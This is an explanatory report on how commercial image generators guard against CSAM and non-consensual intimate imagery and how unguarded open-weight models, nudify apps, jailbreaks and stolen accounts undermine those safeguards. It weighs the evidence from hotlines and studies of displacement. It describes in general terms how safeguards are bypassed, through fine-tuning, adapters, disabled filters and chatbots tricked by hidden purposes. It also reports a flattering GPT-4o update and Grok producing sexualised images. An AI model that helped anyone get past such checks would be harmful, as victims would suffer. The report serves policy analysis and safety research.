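# Unregulated and jailbroken image generators and what they do to commercial safeguards

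## How commercial safeguards work and the routes around them

An image generator makes a picture from a written description or alters a picture that the user supplies. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Runway run generators on their own servers and let customers use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. They prohibit certain images, including sexual images of children and of real people who have not consented, and use a range of safeguards to stop customers from making them. Some other developers publish their models for anyone to download. People modify those models to produce what the companies prohibit, and others sell access to the results through websites and apps. A few people trick or break into the commercial systems themselves. People disagree about how much all this weakens the large providers' safeguards, and the dispute is largely about what each safeguard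 does and where in the system it operates.

Most of the evidence concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). CSAM is imagery of the sexual abuse of children, whether photographed or generated. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report from the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline that finds CSAM and gets it taken down, uses "AI CSAM" for anything made wholly or partly with generative AI. British law prohibits all of it, realistic or not, but other countries' laws vary. NCII means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also counts threats to make or share such images for money, and notes that AI-generated NCII of a child is also CSAM. Providers also prohibit gore, hate imagery and some political fakes, but research on the outside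 tools covers those much less.

### What the software does

A text-to-image model learns from a huge number of captioned pictures, mostly from the internet. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until words in a prompt correspond to shapes, colours, textures and objects. Stable Diffusion and many of its rivals are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it a little at a time, using the prompt to guide each step.

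Such a model can combine things that never appeared together in its training pictures, such as an astronaut riding a horse. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that the same holds for the concepts of a child and of sexual activity. Removing every illegal picture from the training data therefore does not remove the model's ability to make new ones, because lawful pictures may be enough.

An image editor takes a picture and a text prompt and returns a changed version of the picture. Commercial chat products now do this routinely. In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI described a generator inside its chat model that could transform uploaded images, and presented it as a large step beyond its DALL·E 3 series. Downloadable models do it too. Black Forest Labs advertises on the model page for *FLUX.2 [dev]* that users can carry a character or object over from a reference picture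 with no extra training. Image editing matters a great deal for NCII because the raw material is an ordinary photograph of the victim.

### The layers at a commercial provider

No single safeguard works well enough, so developers combine several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update by an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy "defence-in-depth". Developers apply safeguards during training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

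Commercial safeguards begin with the training data. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered the data for DALL·E 2, its first widely used generator. It trained classifiers (programs that sort images into categories) to find violent and sexual pictures, and set them to remove too much rather than too little. They removed about 5% of the dataset, most of which broke no rule. To test the filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model with identical settings, one on raw data and one on filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when asked for it. The filter also removed more pictures of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" became 6% less frequent. OpenAI reduced these changes to about 1% by weighting the remaining pictures differently in training.

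OpenAI over-filtered its training data because a developer can always teach a model something later, while making it forget is much harder. This reasoning is sound for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but outsiders who have a copy of a model can train it on the kind of material the developer filtered out.

Other providers filter as well. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* lists the removal of unsafe and violent images. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) reports that Runway, which makes video and image tools, screens out sexual content involving adults as well as minors.

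The next safeguard is refusal. A developer can train the image model to avoid prohibited content, and in a chat product a language model can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes an initial policy check of this kind. A separate monitoring model then checks the text and any uploaded pictures and can stop the generation. It also checks the finished image and can withhold it from the user.

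OpenAI tested this system with prompts it had designed to produce prohibited images. In the sexual category, one version of the new generator showed a prohibited image in 0.52% of cases and the other in 1.04%, against 2.07% for the previous generator, though the differences are too small to be statistically reliable. Across all categories, 77% of the hostile prompts to the better-performing version ended in a harmless picture, and the system blocked most of the rest. In the sexual category, only about 10% ended in a harmless picture and the system blocked 89%, so the protection came almost entirely from checks around the image model. Some of the blocked requests never reached the model, so the figures don't show what it would have drawn.

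A failure rate of 0.52%, or about one in two hundred, is low for a single request, but determined people try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 41% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. People learn from failures, and some requests will never work. The *International AI Safety Report* finds a higher rate for AI systems in general, with sophisticated attackers getting past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

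The account layer matters because a provider can count one customer's attempts and block that customer. OpenAI said in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it bans any user who tries to generate or upload CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It compares uploads with digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse images, and runs a classifier to catch new ones. If the offender uses another company's app built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI notifies the developer, and it bans developers who let the problem persist. Its investigators also look for banned people who return under new accounts. American law forbids anyone to probe a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, so a company cannot test these defences as freely as it tests its defences against gore.

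The reporting layer produces large numbers that are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American centre for January to June 2026. McDowell writes that Runway made 516 in all of 2025. Neither figure counts offenders or generated images. Many reports concern old material that users uploaded, and OpenAI explains in an earlier child-safety report that one user or picture can lead to several reports. The figures do show that an attempt to misuse a commercial system can end up in a police file.

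### The two releases of 2022

The contrast between guarded and unguarded generators dates from a few months in 2022. In April, OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2 to a limited group of trusted users and kept the model behind an interface. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that those users had made over 3 million images by mid-May. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations and deactivated the accounts. The company was then admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, and it opened a wider beta in July. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page also describes filtered training data, filters on prompts and uploads, measures against realistic faces of real people, and automated and human monitoring.

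Researchers later got some sexual content out of DALL·E 2 despite those safeguards. But Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the history in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anyone used the model successfully and at scale to make NCII of particular people. This doesn't prove that nobody did, since only OpenAI has the logs.

In August 2022 the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model of broadly similar ability, and published the weights. It too came with safeguards. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a licence that made ethical and legal use the user's responsibility, and a safety classifier that was on by default. The announcement added that the classifier's parameters "can be readily adjusted". In practice users could switch it off. Kamachee and colleagues add that nobody can effectively enforce terms of use on a model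 that runs on strangers' computers, that the beta testing reportedly involved no attempt to provoke NCII, and that the training data contained a substantial amount of pornography and some CSAM. (Stability AI filtered the data for a later version more strictly.)

Explaining its decision to publish the model, Stability AI (2023) told the US Congress that open release lets developers freely adapt a model and build new applications on it, which users can then reach through a hosted service. Developers did this with Stable Diffusion, with both good and bad results. At first, people who misused it mostly made pictures of celebrities. Within months, enthusiasts had written software that taught the model a particular face from a few photographs, trained versions on pornography, and built interfaces that needed little expertise. By then, people could be targeted using only a school yearbook picture.

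Sexual deepfakes existed before 2022. Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces into pornography in 2017, and Ding and colleagues cite a count of over 95,000 active users for an early undressing app. Those tools were clumsier and their results less convincing. In 2022, a single general-purpose model became able to make realistic sexual deepfakes, and anyone could keep a copy of it.

### What survives a download

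An open-weight model is one whose weights are public. Most of the safeguard layers no longer apply to a user who downloads one.

| Safeguard | On the provider's servers | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Limits what the model can draw | Remains, but further training can supply what was missing |
| Trained-in avoidance | Steers the model away from prohibited content | Remains at first; further training can undo it |
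| Checks on the request | Block prompts and uploads | Optional: the user can leave them out |
| Checks on the image | Withhold prohibited results | Optional: the user can leave them out |
| Account bans and reports | Identify and stop repeat offenders | Gone, because there is no account |
| Repair or withdrawal | The provider can patch or retire the model | Gone for every copy already made |

It matters whether a safeguard is built into a model's weights or into the software around them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users who hold the model can easily disable external filters, and that nobody can monitor its use centrally. The paper also compares two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version.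 It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, a text model it published openly. The paper also credits open weights with benefits, including independent safety research and a wider spread of power over the technology.

Safeguards inside the weights are vulnerable instead to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of pictures to change what it produces. People commonly use it to get a particular art style or product into their pictures, but it also restores abilities that a developer filtered out. An adapter, often called a LoRA after the method behind it (low-rank adaptation), does the same with less computation by leaving the base model unchanged and adding a small file that modifies its behaviour. The Internet Watch Foundation regards adapters as a main driver of AI CSAM because the files are small, easy to share and usable offline. Casper and colleagues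 write that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make the work laborious.

Black Forest Labs built extensive safeguards into its FLUX.2 models and still published them. It filtered pornography and known CSAM from the training data, then trained the models further to suppress what remained. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company reports that an outside firm tried nearly 4,000 hostile prompts and found over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than in other popular open-weight models. The extra training alone had removed 77% to 98% of the vulnerabilities. The licence for *FLUX.2 [dev]* requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or manual review. The company says it may check known operators at random, but this leaves out operators it doesn't know about. It acknowledges a larger gap in the test, which could not measure how the models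 hold up once someone fine-tunes them or adds an adapter. Much of the misuse of open models starts with such changes. A successor, FLUX 3, went on the European market in July 2026, according to a disclosure by Black Forest Labs (2026).

Several other parties usually come between the developer and the person who ends up with an image, which makes responsibility for any one image hard to assign. Kamachee and colleagues describe how a developer publishes a model on a model-sharing site, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where people upload and download models and adapters. Others modify the model and upload their versions, which still others modify again. Some of these versions end up inside apps for people with no technical knowledge, and the finished pictures spread through social media and specialised sites. There are only a handful of important developers and sharing sites, but far more participants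 further along the chain. Ding and colleagues identify eleven kinds of technology involved, including the search engines that lead people to the apps and the payment processors that collect the money.

### Four routes to a prohibited image

Running a modified open-weight model on one's own computer takes the most effort to set up. The user needs some patience with software and a reasonably powerful machine, though consumer hardware is often enough. Ready-made interfaces and other people's adapters have greatly reduced the skill required since 2022. After setup, each image costs next to nothing. No company receives the prompt or the result, so generating the image is almost undetectable. The risk of detection comes from downloading illegal models, sharing the pictures, or police examining the computer for another reason.

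Most people would find it easier to use a model that somebody else runs. A nudify service is a website, app or bot that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude or sexual image. The user needs no skill to upload a picture and get a result within minutes, often for a fee. The operator receives the victim's photograph and often the user's payment details, which puts the user at risk if the operator keeps records and is forced to hand them over. An operator whose business is making these images has little reason to report its customers, but authorities can put pressure on the companies it depends on, such as its web host, app store or payment processor.

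Jailbreaking a commercial generator means wording or arranging a request so that the system produces something it should refuse. To succeed, the user has to get past the refusal, the request check and the image check all at once. It costs no more than an ordinary account. Methods range from casual rewording to automated attacks that require expertise, and one that works today may stop working after the next update. The risk of detection is high, because every failed attempt runs on the provider's servers under the user's account. Where a company's own safeguards are weak, as xAI's were for its chatbot Grok in late 2025, users need hardly any trickery.

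The remaining route is to use somebody else's account. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group, which the company calls Storm-2139, that used exposed customer credentials to get into commercial AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. Buyers also got detailed instructions for making prohibited content, including NCII of celebrities. They needed money but not the technical ability that the theft and alteration required. Microsoft sued in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. Stolen access defeats the account layer because a ban falls on the customer whose credentials leaked. However, the activity still takes place on the provider's servers, and using stolen access adds computer crime to whatever offence the images involve.

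The routes sometimes overlap. An app that looks like an independent nudify service may be sending its requests to a commercial model through a developer account, which is one reason OpenAI's rules cover developers as well as users.

### A trade mostly in plain sight

Only part of this activity happens on the dark web, on sites that require anonymity software such as Tor. The Internet Watch Foundation finds offenders exchanging custom models there, but it also finds AI-generated child sexual abuse material on mainstream commercial platforms. Non-consensual intimate imagery of adults is supplied largely on the ordinary web.

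Apple and Google ban apps that make non-consensual sexualised images of women, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could easily make them (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026). A follow-up in April found that the stores' search suggestions and advertisements sometimes led people to such apps (Campaign for Accountability, second *TTP Report*, 2026). *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as 'Nudify' Apps Hit 483M Downloads* (Ticong, 2026) put the apps' combined downloads at 483 million. This figure measures little more than reach, because it doesn't count abusive images and some people may have wanted an app for something else.

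The dark web matters more for CSAM, because possession alone can lead to prison, which gives people a strong reason to hide. Even there, an adapter works only with a base model, and developers such as Stability AI release their base models on public websites.

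## The arguments about whether an unguarded alternative cancels a guarded service

When a commercial provider refuses a request, some people give up and others make the same picture with a nudify service or a modified open-weight model. Criminologists call such a shift displacement, which CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* defines as crime that appears elsewhere, or at another time, because of an effort to prevent it. People who disagree about commercial safeguards mostly differ on how much displacement to expect, though some think it matters more who supplied the alternative.

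### The case for futility

The pessimistic argument is older than Stable Diffusion. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven people involved in an open-source program for swapping faces in videos. The project's leaders opposed non-consensual pornography and banned people who asked for help making it. But many interviewees saw no point in building restrictions into the program, because anyone could delete them from the public code. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. Others argued that if the project shut down, its users would move to a rival program.

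The same reasoning applies to commercial image generators. A fake nude harms its victim whichever tool made it. If the user can find a cheap and good enough alternative in a few minutes, a refusal only delays them and protects nobody. Meanwhile, the provider pays for the safeguards and honest customers put up with mistaken refusals.

One leader of the face-swapping project thought restrictions could backfire, because users would copy the program and gather around a version with no ethical rules or moderation. Similarly, safeguards on a commercial service that reports CSAM could push an offender to a private model that nobody monitors. But this is a poor reason for a provider to drop its safeguards, because it would then be making the images itself.

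The people making this argument had a stake in it because it excused their own work. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, but he overlooked it because the reports helped him improve the software. The argument is also somewhat circular, since each developer points to the alternatives, which exist partly because other developers reason the same way. But it could still be correct, and it became harder to dismiss once anyone could keep a copy of Stable Diffusion.

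### The case for friction

One of the eleven disagreed, and thought a built-in restriction would stop a lot of the people who want this sort of pornography, though not the very good programmers, because most of them don't care how the software works and "just want the end result". This is the argument from friction. Friction is the effort, skill, money or risk that a safeguard adds without making the act impossible.

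The argument that safeguards reduce harm by adding friction is most plausible for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), where, as Kamachee and colleagues emphasise, many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. Chloe Rourke made a similar case to a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca). She said that nobody could now remove the technology from the internet, but that making it less accessible would reduce the number of attacks. She added that an obvious Google search returned ten websites that could make such images in minutes. This also supports the opposing argument, because a commercial generator's refusal adds only as much friction as it takes to reach the next tool, and finding one of those websites takes little effort.

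Searches for CSAM provide some evidence that friction deters people. When Google and Microsoft agreed in 2013 to block such searches, ITPro's *Google and Microsoft search blocks won't halt spread of online child abuse* reported a prediction that the blocks would deter some curious people and send criminals elsewhere. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, found that web searches for the material had dropped by 67% in a year. But The Independent reported his warning that people were still using unfiltered search engines in countries such as Russia. The prediction seems to have been roughly right, except that the group who stopped searching was large. Search counts don't measure how much material those who kept searching went on to find.

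A trial on Pornhub in Britain gave a similar result. The site showed a warning and a chatbot to people who searched for sexual images of children, and 82% of them did not appear to search for such images again, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children*. Some of them may have searched on another site.

Research on physical crime also contradicts the idea that displacement is inevitable. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite, a fall in crime outside the targeted area, in 27%. These are shares of observations, not of offenders. Switching is also easier online, because a computer user only has to open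 another tab, while a burglar has to travel to a new street and learn about it.

### The reply from piracy

Kamachee and colleagues call the futility argument the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that safeguards can be worthwhile without stopping everyone, because they prevent accidental and unsophisticated misuse, keep abusive tools from becoming normal, and make it easier to write laws against people who deliberately get around them. They were writing mainly about video generators, for which unguarded open-weight models are already popular, but their reply applies to images as well.

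The paper adds that early choices have lasting effects. The LAION-5B dataset came out in March 2022, researchers reported CSAM in it in December 2023, and its publishers released a cleaned version in August 2024. Models trained on the original are still in common use. This is a good reason to take care before a release, but it also shows that a later repair can achieve little.

Kamachee and colleagues take their main evidence from digital piracy. Pirated files never disappeared from the internet, yet enforcement still changed what people did. They report that legal sales rose 11–14% after pirate links were removed from search results, citing a 2023 review that Michael Smith, a professor of information systems, wrote for the Hudson Institute. The review gives the figure as "more than 14 percent", and only for e-books. The original study, Reimers's *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*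 (2016), compared changes in sales between books that gained protection from piracy and books that didn't. Reimers attributes most of the increase to preventing casual infringement rather than professional piracy, as one would expect if sales rose because piracy became less convenient.

Other evidence on books is less clear. Good e-Reader describes an experiment in which researchers substantially reduced unauthorised copies and saw a small, statistically insignificant rise in sales. When they combined their data with earlier studies, they estimated a rise of about 9%.

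Even if the 14% is right, it doesn't transfer easily to image generators. Someone who can't find a pirated novel can buy it, but there is no lawful version of a fake nude of a classmate. Someone who can't get one might give up or might keep looking, and it's hard to say which is more likely. The 14% also measures a rise in sales, not a fall in piracy. If a book sold 100 copies while pirates downloaded 1,000, a 14% rise in sales might mean that only 14 of those downloads turned into purchases.

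Total piracy is a better comparison, because it includes people who move to another site. Smith reports in *Website Blocking Revisited* that total piracy fell by 22% among people who had used the blocked sites after a round of British website blocks. This is decent evidence that some people stop when their usual source disappears, even though other sources remain.

However, the blocks made the unlawful source harder to reach. The equivalent for image generators would be app stores removing nudify apps, or model-sharing sites removing adapters. A commercial generator that refuses requests is more like a film studio protecting its own copies, and the studies didn't test that kind of protection. They therefore support action against the alternatives more directly than they support a provider's own safeguards.

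Studies of piracy website blocking also suggest that isolated action achieves little. When British internet companies blocked only The Pirate Bay, its users mostly turned to other piracy sites, copies of the blocked site or software that got around the block. Blocking 19 major sites had more effect. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* found that users of those sites then increased their use of paid streaming by 12% on average, ranging from 3.5% for the lightest users of the blocked sites to 23.6% for the heaviest. Even the heaviest users responded, though using a paid service more doesn't mean that they gave up piracy.

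Another difference is that someone who pirates films needs a new file for each one, while someone who has downloaded an image model can use it indefinitely. Making access harder can deter that person only before the download. People who use nudify services are more like film pirates, since they depend on the operator each time.

Restrictions on ordinary pornography may be a closer comparison, and the results are less encouraging. Since 2023, 25 American states have passed age-verification laws that led prominent adult websites to block local visitors. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* estimates that of every 100 hours people had spent on top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never imposed restrictions. About 40 of the other 50 hours continued, 30 through software that hides the user's location and 10 on unrestricted sites, while the remaining 10 disappeared. *Do Age-Verification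 Bills Change Search Behavior?* found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for one that didn't had risen by 48.1%. These users wanted lawful material and could easily find much the same thing on other free sites, so this is probably close to the worst case for friction.

So friction sometimes works, but its effect varies so much between these cases that none of them provides an estimate for image generators.

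### Responsibility for the alternatives

People who argue about friction tend to take the unguarded tools as given. Kamachee and colleagues think this places too little responsibility on the people who supplied them. They argue that a developer that openly releases a capable model without adequate data filtering or further safeguards foreseeably contributes to harm it could have reduced. In their view, a model-sharing site adds to that harm if it doesn't look for and remove models designed for NCII. Someone can hold this view whether or not they think commercial safeguards are futile.

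Their most useful evidence is the history of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered sexual content much more strictly for version 2. Among that version's derivatives on Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 models tagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, compared with 37,075 for version 1. The later SDXL, for which Stability AI appears to have loosened the filtering again, had 19,015. These tags include lawful adult material. More importantly, version 1 remained available, so people who disliked the filtered model could keep using the old one. The counts suggest that filtering made version 2 unattractive to people making sexual content, but not that it reduced the total. It might have done so if every later, better model had been filtered as strictly, because people who wanted sexual content would have been left with ageing software.

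Some of the developers Widder and colleagues interviewed rejected this kind of responsibility altogether. One compared blaming the project to blaming the makers of paint and canvas for an offensive painting. Widder and colleagues answer that a tool's design makes some uses more likely than others. The comparison also fits some suppliers better than others. A general image model has many uses, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that the abilities needed for consensual sexual images are nearly the same as those needed for abusive ones. An adapter that makes sexual images of one real woman is much harder to defend, as is a site that keeps hosting it after a complaint.

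Hosts have some influence over developers, too. The face-swapping project adopted a code of conduct partly because its host, GitHub, had put the project behind a login page. That changed how the community behaved but not what the program could do. Lawmakers can go further. An April 2025 Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.

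### Risk compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. An analyst first identifies the threat and who is likely to carry it out, then establishes how much of it would happen anyway and what defences already exist. The analyst then presents evidence that open models make things worse, estimates how easily the defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and judged six incomplete.

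Kapoor and colleagues also worked through the steps for NCII. People had long made sexual fakes with Photoshop, and by 2020 users of one Telegram bot had used older technology to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models could learn a particular person's appearance, and people without expertise could then use the resulting version. The researchers concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, which makes the conclusion more persuasive.

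They did not conclude that open release should stop. Many image models already ran on a phone or laptop, so they thought it infeasible to prevent the models from spreading, but feasible and justified to crack down on versions tailored for NCII. They credited open models with helping research, spreading power over the technology more widely, and letting users adapt a model without sending private data to a company. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot weigh such benefits against the risks. Two people could therefore agree about the marginal risk for NCII and still disagree about whether to publish a model.

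A model's marginal risk also depends on what it is compared with. Stable Diffusion added a great deal to what people could already do when it came out in 2022, but another open model may add very little now that Stable Diffusion and its descendants are available. If developers judge every release this way, each one can look harmless while the available tools steadily improve, and the argument from marginal risk becomes the futility argument. Kapoor and colleagues also allow for comparing an open release with offering the same model through the developer's own servers. They warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe, and the surge of sexualised images from Grok supports the warning.

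### A worked example

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 casual users would each make one prohibited image on a commercial generator, and 50 determined users would each make 100. The provider blocks all of them. Only 5% of the casual users switch to another tool, compared with 95% of the determined users, and everyone who switches makes as many images as before.

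The block stops 950 casual users and, on average, 2.5 determined ones, or about 91% of the people. It prevents 950 of the casual users' 1,000 images but only 250 of the determined users' 5,000, or 20% of all 6,000 images. Supporters of friction can cite the 91% of people stopped, and those who think the block is futile the 80% of images that people still make.

| Casual users who switch | Determined users who switch | People stopped | Images prevented |
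|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 91% | 20% |
| 50% | 95% | 48% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 93% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The number of people who stop depends mostly on the switching rate among casual users, while the number of images people make depends mostly on the rate among determined users. Each extra percentage point of switching adds 50 images among determined users and 10 among casual users. A policy that makes switching slightly harder for the determined minority could therefore prevent more images than one that stops nearly all the remaining casual users.

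Counting victims can give a result close to either figure. If every casual user targets a different person and every determined user targets two others, there are 1,100 victims and the block spares about 87% of them. If each of the determined users' images shows a different person, it spares only 20%. Victims targeted by several people are harder to protect. If five casual users independently target the same classmate and each has a 95% chance of giving up, there is about a 77% chance that all five do. A count of victims also leaves out CSAM that depicts no real child.

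The result also depends on the assumption that people make the same number of images after switching. In the original example, users make 4,800 images elsewhere. If the new tool never refuses them and they make a quarter more, the total returns to 6,000, and by that measure the block prevents nothing, even though it stopped 91% of the people. If the new tool is awkward and they make half as many, the block prevents 60% of the images.

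The example also leaves out people who never tried the commercial service. Another 50 determined users who already run their own models would add 5,000 images, and the block's share of the larger total would fall from 20% to about 11%, but the commercial safeguards would still prevent the same number of images. A large amount of abuse on outside tools is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that those tools have undermined a particular provider's safeguards.

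### What the evidence would have to supply

To replace the invented numbers, researchers would first need to know how many users are casual and how many are determined, how many images each group makes, and how many people each group targets. Forum studies probably overrepresent determined users, since someone who makes one picture on a whim has little reason to join a forum. Police records are biased towards people who got caught.

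Switching is harder to measure because a provider can see that a customer stopped after a refusal but usually can't tell whether that person gave up or went elsewhere. The operator of a nudify service doesn't know who refused a new customer before. Researchers can look for movement between sites after a closure, as *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) does, but people who lose a specialised site are probably more determined than people refused by a general-purpose generator.

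The quality of the alternatives affects both of the other quantities. Quality here includes price, realism, the skill and equipment a user needs, and the risk of getting caught. These change over time, so a switching rate from 2023, when running a model at home took more patience, may be too low for a year when an app can do the same work from one photograph.

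## What hotlines, police and courts record

Hotlines and police see more CSAM than academic researchers do, because the law forbids most other people to view it. Campaigners and newspapers quote hotline and police figures more often than any others when they argue about AI image generators. But the figures count several different things, and few show which tool made an image.

### How a hotline finds and counts images

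The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is one of the few hotlines allowed to search for CSAM as well as respond to reports from the public. *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes a team of 17 IWF analysts who search the internet, check pages that people have reported and get criminal material removed. Fourteen assessors grade pictures and videos by severity, using the categories in British sentencing guidelines. Software then makes a hash of each file so that nobody has to assess identical copies. Changing a single pixel produces a new hash, so a slightly altered copy counts as a different image.

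Analysts record a file as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates that it is. They used to spot many fakes by eye, but the IWF says they now find almost no visible flaws beyond minor blurring. Analysts therefore probably record some AI images as photographs, and this undercount is likely to grow as generators improve.

AI imagery is still a small part of the IWF hotline's work. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 reports that staff confirmed contained CSAM or led to it. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, also from the IWF, puts the number with realistic AI imagery at 491, up from 193 in 2024. Those 491 reports produced 8,029 images and videos, or about 16 each, so a few large collections could change a year's total.

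### From 13 videos to 3,443

The 8,029 files consisted of 4,586 still images and 3,443 videos. The IWF had found only 13 AI videos in 2024, so the number rose by 26,385%. A percentage calculated from such a small base is very unstable. If analysts had found 13 more videos in 2024, the same 2025 figure would have been a rise of about 13,100%.

The change during 2025 is a better guide to growth than the 26,385% increase. The Japan Times reported that the IWF found 1,286 AI videos in the first half of the year, which leaves 2,157 for the second half, a rise of 68%. AI videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF assessed that year, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

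While AI videos increased in 2025, the number of AI still images fell by about a third. The IWF counted 15,036 AI files over 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them stills. The total for stills and videos therefore rose by only about 15% in 2025. IWF analysts think some people may have switched from stills to videos after several open-weight video models came out that year, though the hotline doesn't record this. If they are right, much of the increase in videos came from people who were already making CSAM and now had a better tool.

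The number of stills has since risen again. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports 6,310 in those six months, about 40% more than in all of 2025. Because 2025 was a low year for stills, 2024 is a more informative comparison, and it suggests that the IWF is now finding them at a little under twice that year's rate.

All these figures measure how much was discovered, not how much was produced. The IWF says its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. If a few analysts spent a month on a forum devoted to AI imagery, the count would rise even without any increase in production. The count also omits images that their makers never share.

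Reports from victims don't depend on where analysts search. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 221 reports in 2025, and 268 in the first half of 2026, in which the child suspected a fake and the IWF confirmed that the imagery was illegal. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing, and reports may have risen partly because more children had heard of the service. But victims' reports and analysts' searches have different biases, and both point to a real increase in 2026.

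### What offenders tell each other

The IWF's analysts also read dark-web forums where offenders discuss their tools. They report that open-weight models, run offline, remain the "tool of choice" for making AI CSAM. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, including some that imitated known abuse victims or child celebrities.

This figure doesn't show how many people used the models or how many images they made, but a few skilled people can supply a large community. The IWF had earlier found one person sharing models of 128 different victims, and its analysts believe he is still active. Popular threads about custom models have had tens of thousands of views.

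Forum members often warn each other against cloud generators, which run on a company's servers, because they worry that the company will keep records that could identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to make CSAM this way. The IWF gives xAI's Grok Imagine as an example of a service they avoid. But in January 2026 one member posted 16 images that he said he had made with Grok Imagine. Three were illegal in Britain, though the IWF couldn't verify where the images came from.

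These warnings are good evidence that the risk of being identified deters some offenders. They also suggest that this deterrent is separate from refusals, because forum members still feared arrest when Grok's safeguards were weak. A commercial provider that keeps records and reports offenders may therefore deter people whom its filters would not have stopped.

The same evidence also suggests displacement. These offenders avoid commercial services because they have a private alternative that works well enough. The IWF cites an estimate that open models are several months behind the best commercial ones, but experts expect that gap to narrow. Nobody can tell from the forums how many members would risk using a commercial service if they had no open model, or how many would give up.

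Analysts found that some members got technical help with setting up open image models from commercial chatbots by hiding their purpose. The safeguard that failed was the chatbot's refusal. The provider's image checks did not apply because the chatbot only gave advice.

Forum members are also unusually cautious. People who don't know that a commercial provider can identify them are less likely to be on a dark-web forum, where others would warn them. Providers' own reports are more likely to include such people.

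### What the American reports count

American companies must report CSAM they become aware of to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, the same page gives more than 400,000, while NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million.

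The difference is about 1.1 million reports from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in data for training AI models. These reports contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a victim. They are evidence about one safeguard, the filtering of training data, rather than about people misusing generators.

| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in training data, reported by Amazon | More than 1.1 million |
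| CSAM in training data, reported by other companies | More than 12,000 |
| A user putting a CSAM file into an AI tool, with no text prompts included | More than 145,000 |
| A user uploading a file and writing prompts to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as sexual chat | More than 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to know what it was | More than 200,000 |

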